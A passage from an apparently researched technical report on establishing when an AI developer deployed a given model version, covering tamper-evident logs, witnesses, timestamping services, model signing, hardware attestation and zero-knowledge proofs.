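3. Combine that with 1–2, which gives 1–4.
4. Combine that with 5–7 and compare the result with the root.

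If the two match, entry 4 was in fourth place in the log when the developer issued that root. The three hashes make up an **inclusion proof**.

Each further hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can have. Twenty hashes are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a log of one million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the proof takes up about 640 bytes. The hashes in the proof do not reveal the other entries unless somebody can guess their wording and test the guess. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing it prevents that.

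A **consistency proof** shows that a newer log still begins with everything that was in an older one. Suppose an auditor recorded the root when the log had four entries, which is the hash now labelled 1–4. To show that the seven-entry log extends the older one, the developer sends a single hash, 5–7. The auditor combines it with the recorded root, and if the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. If the auditor had instead recorded the root after the third entry, the developer would send the hashes 1–2, 3, 4 and 5–7. The auditor would rebuild the old root from the first two, then the new root from all four. Laurie and colleagues put the maximum number of hashes at log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one, where *n* is the number of entries in the newer log. For a million entries that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

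These proofs protect the log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach note that if a log keeper knows nobody will check a summary, it can falsify the entries that summary covers without being caught. Their design needs at least one auditor whom the log keeper cannot corrupt.

The best-known use of Merkle trees in logging is Certificate Transparency. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches for the bank's key. An authority can issue a certificate to an impostor, by mistake or otherwise, so public logs list the certificates and a bank can check them for any it did not order. A log's operator returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. If the operator later cannot supply an inclusion proof for that certificate, the timestamp is evidence against the operator.

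### Witnesses

Laurie and colleagues admit that a log operator can defeat all these checks by showing different people inconsistent versions of the log. The developer could keep two trees, one for the customer and one for the regulator, and each would pass every inclusion and consistency proof. The customer and the regulator would discover the cheating only if they compared roots, and they may not know of each other.

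A **witness** is an outside organisation that compares a log's summaries on others' behalf. It remembers the last summary it accepted and signs a newer one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. It can do this without seeing any of the log's entries. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines a format for these signatures. Its sample summary contains the log's name, the number of entries (20,852,163), the root, the log's own signature and a witness's signature.

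One witness is not enough to rule out conflicting versions of a log. According to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a project that runs public logs of signatures, a witness's signature means only that nobody has presented a conflicting version to that witness. A witness's first signature means even less, because the witness had no earlier summary to compare. According to another message on the list, if two readers rely on entirely different witnesses, the log can show each set of witnesses a different tree and nobody will notice.

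Readers can avoid this by requiring enough signatures. Suppose a log has five witnesses and every reader requires signatures from three. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, so a developer with two versions would need that witness to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers required only two signatures, the developer could use a different pair of witnesses for each version. If they required four, any two groups would share at least three witnesses, and the developer would need all of those to be dishonest.

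If two conflicting summaries surface, they are strong evidence that the developer acted dishonestly, because the developer signed both and an honestly kept log has only one root at any given length.

Public logs suit certificates, which are public anyway, but a developer will not publish its deployment records. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes keeping the log private and sending witnesses only short signed checkpoints. The proposal is an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Each checkpoint contains the log's length and a summary of the log, along with the length and summary from the previous checkpoint. A witness must confirm that this previous checkpoint is the last one it accepted. If it is not, the witness must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence of alteration, never as a technical error to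 retry. A witness that the developer runs does not count.

Under Mih's rules, a developer that publishes checkpoints must announce the maximum interval between them, so a missing checkpoint is a warning sign. The interval also limits backdating. If checkpoints go out every hour and the witness takes up to five minutes to respond, a developer can backdate an entry by at most 65 minutes. Entries written since the last witnessed checkpoint have no more protection than those in an ordinary log.

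The witnesses have only hashes of the entries, so they cannot restore any that the developer loses or withholds. An auditor still needs copies of the entries themselves.

### Recent logs for AI systems

Few commercial products keep logs that reveal tampering. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven popular tools for recording what AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using other software) do. None had cryptographic protection against tampering with stored records. Amazon's cloud service can produce signed hashes of its customers' administrative logs. An auditor should ask for these hashes, but they do not cover a model's prompts and answers.

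Researchers have built prototypes that do better. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events and an anchor on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The researchers tried four attacks, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and counted how often their checks detected the tampering.

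| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With outside anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflicting versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash, but the tree covers that entry too. In the first three rows, the attacker did not change the stored hashes. The fourth row matters most in a dispute with a developer. There, the attacker built a second, internally valid log, as a developer rewriting its own history would, and neither the chain nor the tree caught any of these cases.

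The full system needed about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per event, a negligible delay next to the time a language model takes to answer. At the fees and exchange rate that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With one event per second, anchoring every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of recent history exposed. A model's change log might gain only a few entries a day, so anchoring each one would cost almost nothing.

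### Entries lost in a crash

A program can report that it has saved a log entry before the entry is on the disk, because operating systems first hold new data in memory, which is much faster but is wiped by a power cut. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured how much waiting for the disk slows a system. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks each request to an AI system against a set of rules, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. Without waiting for the disk, it handled 27,193 requests per second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for every record to reach the disk, it handled about 240 per second, and the delay rose to 16 milliseconds.

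In the fast mode, a crash that wipes out one second of unsaved records destroys about 27,000 of them. The system may already have acted on those requests, so a user can have an answer that is missing from the log. Beshane's remedy is to mark each receipt issued in this mode to show that the record has not yet been saved.

After a crash, the prototype discards a half-written final record, but it refuses to open a log with a damaged complete record or a gap in the numbering. These checks would not catch an operator who replaced the whole log with an older copy, because that copy is a valid, shorter log. An auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether its end was lost in a power cut or removed by someone. A receipt or an anchor for a later entry shows that something is missing, but the auditor must check other records to find out whether there was a power cut.

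The developer of a busy chatbot can reasonably skip the 16-millisecond wait for chat requests, but not for entries in the deployment log. A team that releases on 250 working days a year and makes ten entries each time would wait a total of about 40 seconds a year.

### False entries and missing ones

Every method so far protects a record after it is written but cannot establish that the record is true. Mih states that witnesses do not make a record more accurate. If an employee enters "new weights live in Europe" on 17 March but the release did not succeed until the 19th, the log will preserve the mistake. Beshane's prototype accepts the model's identity and the time from whatever program calls it, without checking either. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that whoever holds the signing key in NovaFabric can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

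Because witnesses see only hashes, a developer could also log two contradictory entries without the witnesses noticing. On 17 March it might log one entry recording that Europe had switched and another recording that the switch was postponed. Years later it could produce whichever suited it, with a valid inclusion proof. An auditor should therefore ask for every entry around the disputed date and check the complete run against the anchors, rather than accept one entry with its proof.

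Omissions are an even harder problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their system's goals because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves nothing to protect. Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured completeness in ten test scenarios. NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or tool, but it covered only about 65% of the evidence the scenarios should have produced, because it does not yet capture some kinds of event. A log also cannot prove that the developer kept no other log. According to Mih's draft, nothing can be inferred from one log about a second that the developer never sent to a witness.

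Certificate Transparency is designed for browsers to reject any certificate that is not in a log, so an unlogged certificate would be useless. AI logs lack this safeguard against omission, because a chatbot works equally well whether or not its developer logged the latest change. Software on the customer's side could in principle refuse answers from an unlogged version, but it would first need a trustworthy way to learn which version had answered, such as a report from the hardware that ran it. Without one, a developer that quietly removed a filter on 20 March can hand over a log with a valid chain, sound proofs and five witnesses' signatures, and only evidence from outside the log will reveal the missing entry.

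## Timestamps from outside the company

A customer who kept an emailed hash can show roughly when it arrived, but customers delete emails, and some have ties to the developer. Timestamp services are more reliable. The developer sends a service the hash of a file and receives evidence that the file existed by a certain time, without showing the file to anyone.

### Haber and Stornetta's problem

Replacing a page in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages usually leaves traces, but a digital file can be changed without leaving any. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) therefore looked for a way to stamp the data itself, so that changing a single bit would be apparent and nobody could obtain a stamp with a false date.

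"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" starts with a service that works like a safe-deposit box, recording when a file arrives and keeping a copy. This works, but the service can read the file, large files are expensive to store, and the copy may get lost. To solve these problems, the client instead sends only a hash of the file, and the service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it, so the service has nothing to store.

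A signing service can still sign a false date for a customer it wants to help. Haber and Stornetta propose two remedies. One is to link the certificates. The *n*th certificate is

*C*ₙ = (*n*, *t*ₙ, *id*ₙ, *y*ₙ; *L*ₙ), where *L*ₙ = (*t*ₙ₋₁, *id*ₙ₋₁, *y*ₙ₋₁, H(*L*ₙ₋₁))

Here *t* is the time, *id* identifies the client, *y* is the client's hash and *L* links the certificate to the one before. The service also tells each client who came next. Anyone who doubts a developer's stamp can ask the next client for its certificate, which must contain the developer's hash. To backdate a stamp, the service would have to change certificates that other clients already hold. It cannot post-date one, because the certificate would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. The service could still cheat by inventing a chain of clients longer than the doubter is willing to check.

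The other remedy uses randomly chosen witnesses. The file's hash seeds a random number generator, which picks *k* other clients, and each of them signs the hash and the time. A forger needs a file whose hash picks only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of the clients are dishonest, finding one takes about *ε*⁻ᵏ attempts. With 100 witnesses and half of all clients dishonest, it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or roughly 10³⁰.

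Publishing the hashes makes linking stronger. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta suggest combining many clients' hashes in a Merkle tree and printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the linking scheme since 1995 and prints its hashes in the *New York Times*.

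### An RFC 3161 request and reply

Many services use the simpler signing method, in a format that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out. The document is better known by its number in the internet standards series, RFC 3161. A request to a timestamp authority has these fields:

| Request field | Content |
|---|---|
| version | The version of the format, currently 1 |
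| messageImprint | The name of the hash function and the file's hash |
| reqPolicy (optional) | The published rules under which the client wants the stamp |
| nonce (optional) | A large random number that the reply must repeat, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one |
| certReq (optional) | Whether to include the authority's certificate in the reply |
| extensions (optional) | Extra information; the authority must refuse the request if it does not recognise an extension |

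The reply begins with a status. If the authority refuses, it can give a reason, such as a weak hash function. If it agrees, the reply also contains a signed token:

| Token field | Content |
|---|---|
| version | The version of the token format, currently 1 |
| policy | The rules the authority followed |
| messageImprint | The same hash function and hash as in the request |
| serialNumber | A number the authority never uses twice |
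| genTime | The time in Universal Time, for example 20260317101500Z for 10:15:00 on 17 March 2026 |
| accuracy (optional) | The margin of error, for example one second |
| ordering (optional) | Whether genTime alone is enough to sort this authority's tokens |
| nonce | The random number from the request, if there was one |
| tsa (optional) | A hint at the authority's name |
| extensions (optional) | Any extra information |

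To check the token, an expert hashes the file again, compares the result with the messageImprint and verifies the authority's signature and certificate. The token in the example is accurate to one second, so it was issued between 10:14:59 and 10:15:01, and the file existed by 10:15:01 at the latest. If two tokens each have this accuracy and the ordering field is not set, their times must differ by more than two seconds to establish which came first.

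The authority may not examine the hash beyond checking its length, and it must leave the client's identity out of the token, so a token is not evidence of who made a file or whether its contents are true. *Security guidelines on the appropriate use of qualified electronic time stamps* (2016), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, makes the same point about qualified timestamps. These come from services that EU member states supervise, and they have special legal force. ENISA expects them to be accurate to one second or better.

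Someone who steals the authority's signing key can issue tokens with any date, so nobody can trust even the genuine tokens made with that key. Adams and colleagues suggest two precautions. The authority can keep a record of every token it issues, which may help separate genuine tokens from forgeries, and the client can get a second token from a different authority.

### OpenTimestamps

A public ledger removes the need for an authority. In 2016 the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced OpenTimestamps, a free service that works in four steps:

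1. The user's computer sends a hash to public servers.
2. Every second, a server combines the hashes it has received in a Merkle tree and sends the root to a "calendar" server.
3. The calendar server combines many such roots and puts the result in a Bitcoin transaction.
4. Bitcoin collects transactions into blocks. Each block has an 80-byte header containing a time and the root of a Merkle tree of the block's transactions.

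The proof is a list of instructions for adding bytes before or after the file's hash and hashing the result again. If following them produces the root in a real block's header, the file is at least as old as that block. The proof for Todd's sample file, which contains the words "Hello World!", connects it to block 358,391, dated 15:41:18 on 28 May 2015.

The user gets a provisional proof within about a second, but the calendar server takes a few hours to complete it. A careful user then downloads the finished proof, which can be checked even if the calendar server shuts down. One transaction can cover any number of files. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes how Todd stamped the archive's 750 million files.

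The date is less precise than an authority's, because whoever makes a block also writes its time. These block makers are called miners. Todd expects the time to be right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. For a safer reading, Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, takes the latest time found in the stamped block and the blocks that follow it, and adds two hours. The result can be too early only if dishonest miners made every one of those blocks. If they control half of the mining power, the chance that at least one of seven blocks is honest is

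1 − 0.5⁷ ≈ 99.2%

Tom Harding objected that dishonest miners could build a rival chain of blocks at their own pace, which makes the real odds worse. Todd conceded that his formula assumes miners will not give up income to cheat. But software that follows the main chain, the one with the most computing work behind it, would reject the rival blocks, so an expert should check a proof against an up-to-date copy of the ledger and never against block headers the developer supplies. If dishonest miners control more than half of the computing power, Todd considers the situation "hopeless".

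| | RFC 3161 authority | Hashes in a newspaper | OpenTimestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | One second or better for EU-qualified services | One day, if printed daily | A few hours |
| Cost | Free or a fee, depending on the service | An advertisement, shared among all clients | Free |
| Whom one must trust | The authority | Whoever keeps the old newspapers | Miners with at least half of Bitcoin's computing power |
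| Likeliest failure | A stolen key or a bribed employee | The client loses the hashes that connect the file to the printed root | The calendar server closes before the user has the full proof |

A developer can easily use both an authority and OpenTimestamps, since each request takes about a second. The authority's token gives the precise time, and the ledger limits how far a corrupt authority could have backdated it.

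### Fixing the earliest date too

Like any anchor, these stamps give only a latest possible date for the file's creation. A file stamped on 17 March may have been created a minute earlier or three years earlier. Haber and Stornetta accept that if time can pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating. A stamp would help against the maker of the hiring system, who wants a redesign to look as if it happened before the December deadline. But a developer that published its Californian report late and wants the deployment to look more recent can stamp its March files in June and present them as new.

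Kidnappers photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper to prove that the photo was not taken earlier. Bayer and colleagues apply the same principle to files, since a file that describes an unpredictable event must have been written after it. A **randomness beacon** is a convenient source of unpredictable values. It is a public service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals and keeps the old ones for later checks. The US standards institute NIST designed one that produces a 512-bit number every minute. A record that contains the 09:00 number cannot have been made before 09:00, unless the beacon's operator leaked the number in advance. Combining numbers from two unrelated beacons reduces that risk.

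The hash of a Bitcoin block also works, but the margin for error now has to be subtracted from the block's time instead of added to it. Bitcoin's software accepts blocks dated up to two hours in the future, so a record containing the hash of Todd's sample block, which is dated 15:41:18, was made at 13:41:18 or later.

The beacon's number gives an earliest date only to the record that contains it. A developer can paste today's number next to the hash of last year's weights, so the number doesn't show when the weights were made. It can give something else an earliest date only if it affects how that thing is made. For example, a tester could use the number to choose 50 questions from a list of a million. Nobody could have collected the answers to those 50 in advance without asking a large part of the list. In principle, a developer could also use the number to set the order of the training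 data, but an expert would have to repeat some of the training to check.

In the rollout described earlier, Europe switched to the new weights on 17 March. Suppose an independent auditor can read the files on the European server and uses both kinds of evidence. On the mornings of 16 and 18 March, she waits for the beacon's 09:00 number, hashes the weights, writes the number and the hash in a record, and has an authority timestamp it to within one second.

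| Date | Weights on the server | Beacon number published | Stamp | The record dates from between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Old | 09:00:00 | 09:12:30 | 09:00:00 and 09:12:31 |
| 18 March | New | 09:00:00 | 09:09:40 | 09:00:00 and 09:09:41 |

The switch therefore happened between 09:00:00 on 16 March and 09:09:41 on 18 March, a range of just over 48 hours. The beacon number in the record of the old weights fixes the start of the range, and the stamp on the record of the new weights fixes the end. Without the beacon number, the start would be uncertain, because someone could argue that the auditor wrote the record of the old weights in February and stamped it in March.

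This still depends on the auditor's honesty, because she could have copied the old hash from her February notes instead of reading the server. The records would be much weaker evidence if the developer's own staff had written them.

### Stamping a whole model

A served model consists of many files, so the developer should hash every weights file and every part of the configuration, and list the hashes in a **manifest**. One timestamp on the manifest then covers them all.

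The weights take by far the longest to hash. One terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes, so at an assumed speed of 2 GB per second:

1,000 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 500 seconds

One machine would need a little over eight minutes to hash the files, and ten machines sharing them would need 50 seconds. When an engineer later edits the system prompt, only that small file needs a new hash before the developer timestamps the new manifest.

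Separate hashes also show which part changed. If two manifests differ only in the line for the filter rules, the developer changed the filter and left the weights alone. But a manifest covers only what the developer puts in it. Feature flags, for example, are often stored on a vendor's servers, so someone has to export them to a file before they can be hashed.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard format for signed manifests on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. An OMS file lists the hash of every file in the model, and one signature covers the whole list. The OMS file is stored alongside the model, so the model's own files don't change. The developer can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore. An ordinary key gives no reliable date, so a manifest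 signed with one still needs a timestamp.

### Sigstore

Sigstore is a free system for signing software without keeping a long-lived secret key. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as an email account, and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The developer's computer creates a key, signs the manifest and deletes the key. Anyone checking the signature later needs evidence that it was made during those ten minutes, either an RFC 3161 token or an entry in Rekor, Sigstore's public tamper-evident log. If the developer uses the public service, this date comes from outside the company. Companies can also run private copies of Sigstore, whose dates are only as trustworthy as the company running them.

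A recent flaw in Sigstore shows why it matters which data a timestamp covers. According to *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for which one fixed 64-byte signature was valid for every file. A timestamp on a signed file usually covers the signature, not the file. An attacker with one stolen login could therefore reuse an old signature and its genuine timestamp on a new file, long after the certificate had expired. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it the same day. Experts should check signatures with updated software, and developers can avoid the problem by timestamping the manifest as well as the signature.

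Sigstore is well established for ordinary software. npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, has supported it since 2023, and PyPI, the main one for Python, since 2024. Both now create signed statements of origin by default for projects that publish through certain automated systems (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

These statements helped investigators after an attack in December 2024 on Ultralytics, a company known for image-recognition models. The first malicious releases came out of the company's own release system and had valid statements, so a valid statement did not prove that a release was legitimate. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token. Those releases had no statements, which let investigators tell the two groups apart.

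Signing is less common for models. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped to write the OMS specification, reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, where most developers of open models publish, has more than 2 million models. It warns that many such sites offer little cryptographic assurance about how a model has changed, and that people can edit or remove the model's metadata. An auditor therefore can't count on finding a signed and timestamped manifest.

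### Old copies of open weights

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, so the owner can rewrite the repository's history. A repository that shows one upload in March may have had five uploads. The auditor should therefore ask Hugging Face for its own upload records.

Copies held by other people are often easier to get. Hugging Face's standard download software stores files under the hash of the commit they came from, so a university that downloaded the model in April may have both the weights and the old commit hash. If that commit is missing from the repository's current history, somebody has rewritten the history. The auditor can date the copy using a backup, a download log or a paper that quoted the hash at the time. Matching copies from two unconnected organisations are stronger evidence than a single copy.

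Mirrors, sites that regularly copy other sites' files, can establish both the earliest and latest times a developer could have replaced a model's published files. If a mirror checks the original site every night, and its log shows the old weights on 16 March and the new ones on 17 March, the developer replaced the files between those two checks. Without a log of checks, an old version on the mirror may only mean that the mirror was out of date.

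Todd considers whether a two-year-old copy of a defendant's website on a public archive is authentic. A timestamp greatly reduces the number of people who could have tampered with the copy, because a forger would have had to break into the archive before anyone knew there would be a lawsuit. It doesn't prove that the copy is authentic. The same reasoning applies to an archived page that lists a model's file hashes.

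### Renewing old evidence

Under the AI Act's ten-year rule for documentation, a court in 2037 may have to assess a timestamp from 2027. By then the authority's certificate will probably have expired. Expiry alone does not invalidate the timestamp if the expert can still show that the certificate was valid when the authority used it. According to Adams and colleagues, if an authority revokes a certificate for an ordinary reason, such as closing down, and records that reason, the timestamps it issued before the revocation remain valid. If it records no reason, all of them become invalid.

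Weak algorithms are a bigger danger. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to replace older cryptography faster. The NSA accepts the signature curves P-384 and P-521 for now but leaves out the very common P-256 (Hurst, 2026, *Where else does P-256 live?*). A day later Google announced that its Chrome browser will reject website certificates that depend on an authority with a P-256 key from March 2027. A British official saw "no immediate threat" (Martin, 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*).

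The Chrome decision concerns websites, but timestamps and signed manifests may use the same curve. Sigstore originally used P-256 everywhere and has since added a choice of algorithms, according to the security firm Trail of Bits, quoted in Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026). If someone could forge P-256 signatures, a new token with an old date would look genuine. An OpenTimestamps proof would still be reliable, because it connects the file to the block with hashes alone. Haber and Stornetta pointed out in 1991 that linked hashes establish the time without signatures.

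Evidence can be protected by stamping it again with a stronger method before the old one fails. Haber and Stornetta first proposed stamping only the old certificate, and Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later. The new stamp must cover both the file and the certificate, because if the old hash function breaks, a forger may be able to make a second file that fits the same certificate.

RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, sets out a procedure for this. If only the signature is getting weak, a new timestamp over the old one is enough. If the hash function is getting weak, the archive must hash the original files again with a stronger function and timestamp the new hashes together with the old evidence. The developer must therefore still have the weights, and hashing a one-terabyte model again takes another 500 seconds at the speed assumed earlier.

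Replacement signatures are already available. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* recommends ML-DSA, which should resist quantum computers. An ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method. The extra size is a burden for websites that send millions of signatures, but not for a developer that stamps a few manifests a day.

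### Stamped versions that nobody disclosed or used

A developer can stamp several versions and later reveal only the one that suits it, as with contradictory log entries. The maker of the hiring system could stamp three possible redesigns in November 2027, deploy one in January, and claim it had been in use since November. An outsider would have no practical way to find the other two stamps, because RFC 3161 tokens don't name the client and OpenTimestamps publishes only combined hashes.

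Haber and Stornetta believe that routine stamping limits this kind of cheating. If a company stamps every document on the day it is made, then by the time anyone knows which documents are damaging, it will usually be too late to tamper with them. Routine stamping works less well for legal deadlines, which developers know years in advance. A better safeguard is to keep the manifests in a witnessed log, so that an auditor can demand all of them.

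Even a complete set of manifests shows only which files the developer had and when. The weights in a manifest stamped on 17 March may have gone live that night, run for an hour in a test, or stayed in storage while users still got the old version.

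## Proving which version was running

To connect a stamped file to the service, someone has to examine the system while it is running. Hashing the files on a server's disk is not enough, because the server may have loaded a different copy into memory. The server's chip can sign a statement about the software it loaded. The evidence can also come from a mathematical proof that accompanies an answer, or from an independent inspector who examines the machines.

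### Hardware attestation

A **trusted execution environment** is a protected part of a processor. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change what runs inside it. The processor can also report what code it loaded there. Intel and AMD build them into server processors, and NVIDIA has extended the protection to its graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of a language model's arithmetic.

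Suppose an auditor wants to know which version a European server is running at 09:00 on 18 March. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) and the documentation of Prem, a company that sells private AI hosting, describe much the same procedure:

1. When the server starts, the processor hashes the code it loads into the protected environment. The result is called the measurement.
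2. That code hashes the weights before using them.
3. The auditor sends the server a fresh random value.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the hash of the weights and the random value together, using a key that the chip maker has certified.
5. The auditor checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates back to the chip maker. She confirms that the random value is hers and compares the measurement with a published list. She also checks that debugging is switched off and that the chip's own software is recent enough.

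Step 2 is added for AI models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a server that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result. A valid signature at 09:00 therefore shows that the measured software was running then and still reported the hash from startup. Someone has to read the code to determine whether the weights could have been swapped between startup and 09:00.

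A dishonest developer could forward the auditor's question to an honest machine while a different one serves customers. To prevent this, the signed statement can include the public key for the encrypted connection, so that only the attested machine can read what the auditor sends. Knauth and colleagues built this into ordinary web encryption in 2018. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that somebody must still decide which software and models to approve.

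That list of approved measurements is useful only if the auditor knows what each one stands for. If the developer publishes its source code and build instructions, outsiders can build the program and check whether they get the same measurement. The list can also control access to keys. Under NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which covers the hosting of other companies' models, a software image's hash must be on a register before the image can receive its production keys. If an outside company ran that register, its records would show when each image first got its keys.

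The random value also helps date the signature. If the auditor sends it at 09:00:00 and receives the signed reply at 09:00:02, the chip signed between those two times. A court would have only her word for these times unless she uses the beacon's 09:00 number as the random value and has an authority timestamp the reply. If she does both, the court no longer has to trust that she read the server honestly, because she cannot produce the chip's signature herself.

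### What the measurement leaves out

The basic measurement covers the software loaded at launch, and much of what shapes an answer arrives later or runs elsewhere.

| Part | Why the measurement often misses it | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The server fetches them after it starts | Have the measured code hash them and report the result |
| System prompt | Another server adds it to each request | Sign a hash of the prompt with each answer |
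| Fine-tuned additions and steering vectors | The server loads them for some requests only | Hash each one when it is loaded |
| Filters | They often run on separate machines | Attest those machines too |
| Sampling settings and feature flags | Engineers change them while the server runs | Fix them in the measured code, or sign them with each answer |
| Routing | It happens before the request arrives | Have the customer's software check which server it has reached |
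| Retrieved documents | The collection changes constantly | Sign a hash of the documents used |

An auditor should check each of these parts separately, because a developer can truthfully report an unchanged measurement on the day it removes a filter.

*Trusted Model Environment* covers more than most designs because its signature links the output to the weights, the inputs and the system prompt. Generating a hardware signature for every answer would be slow, so the chip certifies a second key once, and the protected software uses that key to sign later answers. If the woman in Ohio had kept an answer with such a signature, her lawyers could identify the version that produced it without the developer's routing records.

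### The cost of running a model this way

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to catch a provider that advertises one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. Its final version concludes that tests on a model's outputs are unreliable and that trusted execution environments can guarantee the model's identity with "only a modest performance overhead".

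Later measurements mostly agree, but the overhead depends on the serving software. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a loss of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Researchers at Virginia Tech found losses of 1–13% with vLLM and 3–66% with SGLang, two popular serving programs.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain much of this spread. The processor and the GPU exchange encrypted commands, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In a test with about 181 commands per step, the protected system took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one when the software sent the commands one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent the whole step as a single package. With good settings, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5%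 of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight, while standard software could lose 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in low figures. NVIDIA reports similar results but has the same interest. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works.

For a developer that already has suitable chips, the running costs of attestation would be a weak reason to reject it. The engineering work is a better objection, since every update needs a new approved measurement.

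### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024. When an iPhone cannot handle an AI request itself, it can send the request to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers designed so that even Apple's staff cannot read what users send. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the phone checks a server:

1. Apple publishes the measurement of every software release in a public log that nobody can rewrite without detection.
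2. The phone obtains signed measurements from a few servers.
3. It encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log.

In Apple's system, a server running unlogged software cannot decrypt a user's request, a safeguard that ordinary AI logs lack. A release therefore cannot have served users' devices before the date it entered the log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant update comes out if that is sooner, so outsiders may know for up to three months that a release exists without being able to inspect it.

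Apple says the model files have the same protection against tampering as the code. But its security guide also has a section on settings and downloaded files that can change how a server behaves while running, according to a copy of the guide's contents list on ConductAtlas. An auditor would need to ask which of these settings and files the measurement covers.

*OpenPcc* (2026) criticises the original design because Apple both ran the service and made the chips used to verify it. Outsiders could inspect the published programs but could not rebuild all of them from source. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that attestation of any component that could leak user data will depend on at least two independent vendors. One of the chips is Google's Titan, which Google Cloud says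 protects the integrity of the startup process. Apple introduced the protections gradually over the summer, so anyone investigating a change from July 2026 must find out which were active on the day it happened.

Other developers have published less. In 2025, Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, and Anthropic published a high-level design. *OpenPcc* found that neither company had released the programs or their source code, so outsiders had nothing to compare a measurement with. *OpenPcc* also presents an open-source alternative that uses commercially available Intel and NVIDIA chips, but it is a prototype tested with a small Llama model.

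All these systems were built for privacy. A company that adopts one to reassure customers about their data also gets good evidence of which software was running at what time, as long as someone saves the signed measurements.

### Mathematical proofs of an answer

A **zero-knowledge proof** can show that particular weights produced an answer, without special hardware or revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the provider to one set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights give that output for that input.

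Checking the proof is much faster than repeating the work, because the checker tests the calculation at random points. A simpler form of random checking works for multiplying large grids of numbers, which language models do constantly. To test a claim that A × B = C, the checker generates a column of random numbers *r* and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For grids with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion to recompute A × B. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, uses a more elaborate form of random checking and adds cryptography to hide the weights.

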